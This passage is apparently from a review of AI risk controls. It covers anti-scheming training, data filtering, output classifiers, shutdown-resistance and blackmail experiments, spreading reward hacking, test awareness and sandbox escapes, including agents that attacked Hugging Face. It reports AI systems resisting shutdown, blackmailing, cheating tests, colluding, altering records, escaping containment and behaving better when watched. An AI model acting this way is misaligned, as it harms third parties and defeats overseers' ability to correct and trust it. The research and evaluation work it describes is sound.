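The gap between supervisor and system is also artificial. A small model and a large one from the same company have learned from similar data and may reason in similar ways, which may not be true of people and an AGI. Burns and colleagues add that their student models were trained on a great deal of human work at the level the tests required. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out, because no one will have written it down. A future system may also understand people's typical mistakes very well, which would make them easier to copy than a small model's mistakes.

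Tasks with known answers are convenient for research, but developers need scalable oversight least on these tasks. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with value judgements and other subjective questions, where it is harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. In mathematics, their measure counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A supervisor deciding whether a research plan is safe also needs to know whether the reasoning is right.

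Finally, most of the stronger models were cooperative. The debaters in the 2024 experiments had received training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. Weak-to-strong tests assume that the student is trying to do the task, but a model that can recognise tests could try only during them. Debate also requires the two systems to genuinely oppose each other.

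Kenton and colleagues began to study this problem in 2026 by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training with a critic overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. They call this a relatively mild test because the model had only been told to mislead the judge and had not learned to do so in earlier training.

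## Experiments on controls built into models

Scalable oversight helps developers judge a model's work. Other controls change how the model behaves, what it knows or which of its answers reach the user. Experimenters can test these controls by counting failures with and without them. Many published counts are encouraging, but most rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

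### Safety training

A language model first learns to predict text, and safety training then shapes how it behaves. In one method, deliberative alignment, the model learns a written set of rules and practises reasoning about them before it acts.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this method by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception. The trial aimed to reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, hiding relevant information or deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on rules against covert action, then tested them in more than 180 simulated environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

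That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, though not an end to the problem. At 0.4%, a company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day would still get about 40 covert actions a day. (Ordinary tasks probably offer less temptation than the test scenarios did.)

Some of the reduction in covert actions that Schoen and colleagues found may reflect better recognition of tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it. The trial also did not establish whether the training would work on a model that already had harmful goals of its own, which is the case that matters most for AGI.

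Results for later models are mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in which four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. UK AISI found no confirmed cases of the models sabotaging safety research. In a later round, it presented newer models with sabotage that was already under way. Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued it, while Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Mythos Preview 7%. The institute advises caution about these results because its tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise the tests.

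Claude Mythos 5 did much worse in a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model can evidently recognise that an action is harmful and still take it, which is a problem for any training method that relies on reasoning about rules.

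XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and it is hard to tell which from test results alone.

Safety training also has to remain effective after further training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, although nobody had trained them to do so.

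### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to share dangerous information usually still has it. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and train them further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that further training can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer. They instead tried to prevent the model from learning the information.

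One filter checks every document in the training data against a list of terms associated with biological threats. If a document contains at least two of them, a small AI model classifies it as one to keep or remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every document that the list flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They used harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question in the standard set has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

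On that harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, at first did about as well as filtering. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly wore away its effect but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to.

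Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

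These were small models, and the questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. Unlike these models, an AGI could do original research, so it might work out what its developers had left out.

Some dangerous abilities are also hard to remove without losing useful ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but could also help with cyberattacks. Filtering seems best suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts. Many fears about AGI concern general abilities such as planning and persuasion, and developers could not remove the text that teaches these and still have a useful system.

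### Filters on inputs and outputs

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and filter its inputs and outputs. The filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic built for one of its Claude models. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained the filters on the examples. They then ran 10,000 computer-generated attempts to obtain forbidden information. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power.

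A determined person can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying, so this figure is only a rough guide. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to defeat a demonstration version with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed every level.

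Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a quick check covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough one. It needed about one-fortieth as much computing power as the paper's baseline filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It also held up well during more than 1,700 hours of organised attempts to defeat it.

Even at that low refusal rate, most blocked requests are probably harmless. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a million requests contain ten dangerous ones. The filter would block about 500 of the million, so at least 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A company can tolerate so few mistaken refusals, but they would be more troublesome if the filter covered dozens of subjects.

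The filter trials are among the best available evidence about a risk control because they report the failure rate with and without the control, as well as its drawbacks. However, they deal with misuse. A filter that recognises questions about weapons does nothing about an agent that pursues its own goal through ordinary-looking steps. It also gives no protection once a model's weights are public, since users can run the model without the filter.

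Developers use monitors to oversee agents. A monitor is typically an AI model that reads another model's actions and written reasoning and can stop it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### Shutdown instructions

The theory of shutdown concerns idealised agents, but experimenters can test whether a language model stops a task when told to. Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive test of this kind.

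Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems to solve, and the models had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

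At that stage, the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added one, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that shutdown came before the current task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind think that unclear instructions explain most of the resistance to shutdown. When they told three leading models to comply by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, a reason unlikely to reduce resistance if the models were trying to survive.

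Thorstad adds that the models had no opportunity to do serious harm, that the study used a single task, and that the resistance came largely from one model. He reads the results for most of the other 12 as evidence against widespread resistance. Schlatter and colleagues conclude more cautiously that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be difficult to remove.

The DeepMind result weakens the claim that these models wanted to stay on, but it offers less reassurance about the instruction as a control. Somebody stopping a system in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording, and even if failures are rare, the chance of at least one rises with the number of copies running. If each of 100 copies independently ignored the order 2% of the time, at least one would keep running in 87% of emergencies.

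The result of a 2025 experiment is harder to blame on unclear instructions. Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was contrived, which matters a good deal for interpreting the result, because a model might treat such a neat opportunity for blackmail as part of a story.

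### Rejecting bad work

A natural control for teams of AI agents is to check each agent's work and reject anything improper. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether rejecting a cheat stops other agents from copying it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, with further tests on open ones.

The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed and only a forbidden trick could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

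In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, and Vaid traced this to a single sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

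An AI reviewer then read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat, almost always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) still went on to cheat themselves. That is far below 94% but about five times the rate for agents working alone.

Vaid also tried other responses. The figures below come from separate experiments, so only the two figures in each row are directly comparable.

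| Response to the cheat | Agents who cheated without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The record notes that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The record admits that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent posts one warning | 76% | 15% |
| Honest agents post two warnings | 76% | 3% |

A warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule worked much better than a label on the cheat. The warning worked less well once the cheat was recorded as accepted, and 82% of agents in that case still cheated after a warning. A check that wrongly approves bad work may therefore do lasting damage, because the approval makes later corrections less effective.

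Vaid suggests two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. The shared record also supplies a method, since it contains working code that passes a test honest code can't pass. The second explanation would account for copying after a rejection. If it is right, keeping rejected cheats out of the record could be a simple improvement, though Vaid did not report testing this.

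Some results are more reassuring. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

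All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But cheating has also spread when nobody planted it. Constantin (2026) reports, in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, so teams may spread honest warnings as well as bad habits.

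### Pre-deployment evaluation and test awareness

Developers and outside evaluators test models before release to decide whether the other controls are sufficient, and a bad result can delay or change the release.

The tests must be hard enough to find the limit of what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tasks. It judged that the model was unlikely to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

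Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model over the internet and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This is much better than a company evaluating its own model alone, but weaker than inspection by an evaluator with a right to access.

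Models can also cheat in ability tests, so a high score might reflect cheating instead of the skill the test was meant to measure. UK AISI built a monitor to count attempts to cheat and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some.

The most serious weakness is test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Joe O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could use it to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or to appear more cooperative than it is. The second behaviour resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding it.

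Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) also reports, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

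A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced, and it might behave identically either way. Anthropic's own audits try to come closer to measuring how test awareness affects behaviour. Investigators examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far this awareness shaped an actual choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

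A model can behave very differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the model's conclusion may not explain the whole difference.

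A perfect test score is weaker evidence if the model behaves well whenever it identifies a possible test, and the score alone does not show whether it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs. If it behaves the same in tests and in use, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if it identifies 96% of the runs as possible tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 40 runs are informative. The evaluator can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7% when the model does not identify a possible test.

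Test awareness casts more doubt on safety training than on other controls, because training can teach a model to behave well only when it seems to be watched. The low rates of sabotage in newer models and the shutdown results could reflect either generally good behavior or good behavior under observation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts overall, but more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments may also reflect test awareness, since a programming problem with a broken test and a rule against cheating looks much like an evaluation.

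Trials of filters and data removal are less exposed to deception by the model. A filter is a separate program that classifies text, and attempts to defeat it measure whether the text gets through, whatever the main model believes. A model could pretend not to know some biology, but the small models in the filtering experiments showed no sign of this, and the pretence would be hard to keep up through thousands of steps of further training on the subject. With a more capable model, however, an evaluator would have to rule out deliberate underperformance before concluding that the knowledge was gone.

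Bad test results also remain more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing a model's misbehavior in a test on the grounds that the model may have believed nobody real could get hurt. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. If a model can convince itself that real people are imaginary, it may harm them because of that belief.

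The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that evaluation before release can't be the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, responding to incidents and periodically renewing permission to operate. These measures would catch some failures that evaluators miss because a model detects tests and behaves differently during them, as long as the first failure is small enough to recover from.

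## Containment of AI agents in tests and incidents

Containment is now a routine control because AI agents often work in sandboxes. It matters most in tests of hacking ability, where developers switch off some of a model's other safeguards to find out what it can do. In July 2026, containment failed during such a test at OpenAI, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

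### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service in May. Some of these agents had been stuck on tasks they could not complete. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

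OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents launched in the new tests isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on a shared message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

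Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a day after an alarm about activity inside its own research systems, where agents had also been extending their access.

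OpenAI's response is a rare field record of an emergency stop. The company halted the test soon after looking into the alarm, and by 23 July it had reports that every job using that family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. Stopping everything took about ten days from the alarm.

### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce answers that looked right, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers.

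Storing the solutions more securely would remove a reason to steal them, but not the agents' interest in how they were being graded.

Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. The version of the investigation posted on LessWrong mentions one agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious. In Vaid's experiments, agents were similarly ready to copy other agents' cheating, though on harmless programming problems.

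OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own chronology, impossible tasks and a message board had already led to unauthorised internet access in May.

OpenAI also stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards its customers get. In a later test, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. Even if each agent is a hundred times less likely to attack, group attacks may not be a hundred times rarer, because one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others.

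### Changes and open questions

Among its first changes, OpenAI cut off research agents' outside network access and removed the internal service they had misused. It accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. OpenAI now writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and its longer-term plan includes overlapping controls, AI systems that continually try to break the containment, monitors that read models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents.

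The outside investigation cannot confirm that these changes are enough. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards, the planned fixes or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. They worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had altered, though the alterations the investigators found were small.

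METR has called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. One LessWrong reader wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have.

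### How often containment fails

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

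Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet. Even a perfectly designed container would not have helped if it had been misconfigured in the same way.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The second covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but that rate means little because the transcripts included many kinds of run in which the model may have had no way to escape. The original three incidents in 141,000 transcripts give a rate of about one in 47,000. Even this rate combines different models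 and setups, and it leaves out less serious escapes.

Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after the victim had announced it. An incident proves that one containment setup failed under particular conditions, but not whether a better one would have held. Estimating how often such setups fail would also require counting the sandboxes that held when models tried to leave them, and companies rarely publish that number.

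In the UK AISI incident of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the incident was not a containment failure. The figure shows how one model behaved when little except its own restraint kept it within the task. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation and found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

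### Tests in weakened sandboxes

Experimenters can count successes as well as failures. Anthropic tests its models with Siren, a set of routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Something outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task. Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. The weakened sandboxes ran inside a stronger one to protect real systems.

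A separate Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios showed a large improvement between models. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox, such as files or credentials, in 39% of scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misusing what is there, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Misuse fell from 25.8% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 12.7% with Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% with Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models. But these newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and those are containment failures even if the model then does nothing wrong. The lower misuse rates are mainly evidence of how the models behave once they have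 a way out, and provide little evidence of how strong the sandboxes are.

There are several possible reasons for the fall:

- **Less ability.** This is unlikely. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.
- **Better training.** Anthropic isn't sure why its models improved but thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. If the training exercises closely resembled the tests, the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.
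- **Test awareness.** A model that suspects a trap may leave the bait alone. But in the Anthropic audits that cheema discusses, it shaped choices about equally often in Mythos 5.1 (35% of transcripts) and Opus 5.5 (36%), while their misuse rates in Siren were far apart. Test awareness alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference between those two, although the audits used different scenarios.

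Anthropic also tried changing the instructions and tools it gave the models. Faisal reports these effects on how often they reached outside:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Describing the sandbox and stating six rules about its limits | 68–96% fewer cases |
| Removing text that gave the model broad authority or told it to search thoroughly | 23–26 points lower in five of six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7–33 points lower |
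| Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 points' difference |

With the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on actions all in place, the models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that comparison, because its walls were deliberately weak. Anthropic itself says that the measures don't replace properly configuring and repairing sandboxes. Rules also have a mixed record outside Siren. ExploitGym's instructions made clear which methods were allowed, but OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to get round them. In Anthropic's four incidents, the description of the sandbox was false.

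Siren also tests each agent alone, whereas the July agents shared discoveries and divided the work. Low rates for single agents may not hold for large groups.

### What the theorists predicted

Babcock and colleagues required a container to have no uncontrolled channels, to leave nothing behind after a reset, and to keep test records that the system could not alter. None of these requirements was met in July. Agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, later agents reused material left by earlier ones, and some agents changed their own records. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that owners would loosen constraints to make a system more useful. OpenAI did allow some outside access because its research needed software packages and web pages.

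Bostrom's tripwires were supposed to shut a system down automatically. OpenAI's alarm on 27 June only alerted people, and they let the test continue.

The theorists worried most about a single superintelligence that would persuade its human keepers to release it. In July, agents that were only trying to pass a test put pressure on other agents instead. The failure is more worrying because these agents were well short of superintelligence, which suggests that ordinary containment may be inadequate even before much stronger systems arrive. In a post on securing agents, Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

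The proof that perfect containment is impossible concerns a program that predicts harm without error. OpenAI's container had flaws that its engineers could repair once they knew about them, so the incident doesn't confirm the proof. None of these cases tested "heavy" containment, so they provide no direct evidence on whether it would work.

### Deciding without a failure rate

Governments and developers have to decide how to handle containment without knowing how often it fails. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site on 4 December, addresses this problem. The views in it are the writers' own, not the OECD's. It begins with recent escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. For many AI risks, nobody can estimate probability or severity with confidence, and waiting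 for conclusive data may mean acting too late.

A guide for policymakers, written with the support of the Montreal AI institute Mila, puts more weight on resilience. It recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves. For containment, this would favour separating test runs so that one escape doesn't help the others, and rehearsing a shutdown that takes much less than ten days. Both measures would be worth considering whether sandboxes fail once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

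Learning from each failure works best when the first failures are small. Hugging Face contained the July attack, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. If so, people might not be able to recover from later failures, and prevention would have to come first. However, prevention slows research, and without even a rough failure rate it is hard to judge how much delay stronger containment would justify.

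## Company commitments and safety law in practice

Companies have promised many risk controls, and a few governments now require some of them, but neither knows how often those controls fail. It is easy to confuse whether a company or government has adopted a control, whether people follow it, and whether it reduces harm. A developer might promise to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, then skip the test when a release is running late. Or it might run every test on time without making anyone safer, because the test can't detect that knowledge.

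Anyone can check whether a company has adopted a safety policy by reading what it has published. Checking whether staff follow the policy usually requires internal records. Finding out whether it reduces harm also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Nearly all the available evidence is about adoption and compliance.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes 31 reports that organisations filed between June and September 2026 under the G7's voluntary reporting scheme. The latest form combines tick boxes with written descriptions, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice. A ticked box is reasonable evidence that an organisation has adopted a practice and weaker evidence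 that staff follow it, but it does not show whether the practice reduces harm.

### Frontier safety frameworks and safety cases

A frontier safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The framework lists the precautions a model needs once it reaches the threshold, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft. Finally, someone examines the test results and decides whether to proceed or stop.

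Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early framework of this kind, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version paired capability levels with required precautions called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. It also agreed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

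Such a rule can fail if the tests miss the capability, the precautions don't work, or the person in charge overrules the result. A vague threshold, such as "significant help" to novices, also lets the developer decide what counts as significant after seeing the test results. A threshold such as "doubles the share of novices who complete the task" would settle that in advance. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices with language models did no better than novices without them, would have fallen well below it.

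A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. The main claim might be that an AI agent won't carry out a cyberattack while working inside a company. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for example that the agent lacks the skill or that its sandbox would contain it, and supports each with evidence. Under a threshold rule, a developer can usually go ahead with a model if the tests find nothing, but in a safety case the developer also has to show that the tests would have found the problem if it existed.

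British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, but a safety case does not guarantee safety. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. AI developers could make the same mistake after years without a catastrophe.

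### Anthropic's decision on pausing

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its policy was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

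The main reason for dropping the pause was competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Whether a pause by a careful developer reduces risk depends on what its competitors would do. In an invented example, the careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 15% chance. If only the winner of the race builds a dangerous system, and the careful developer is ahead, a pause that lets the rival win raises the risk from 5% to 15%. If both would build their systems anyway, and the risks are independent, a pause by the careful developer lowers the combined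 risk from about 19% to 15%. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality, and a pause might also persuade others to slow down.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

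The critics' broader point is strong. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a developer reaches the threshold without its precautions ready, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence that the company would keep the promise when doing so became hard. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure won't restrain a company in a race, which is when theorists expect developers to neglect safety.

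Changes like this also make compliance harder to study, because a company can avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy, which took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, making four in about three months. Revisions can improve a policy, but an evaluator has to record whether the rules became weaker as well as whether the company followed them.

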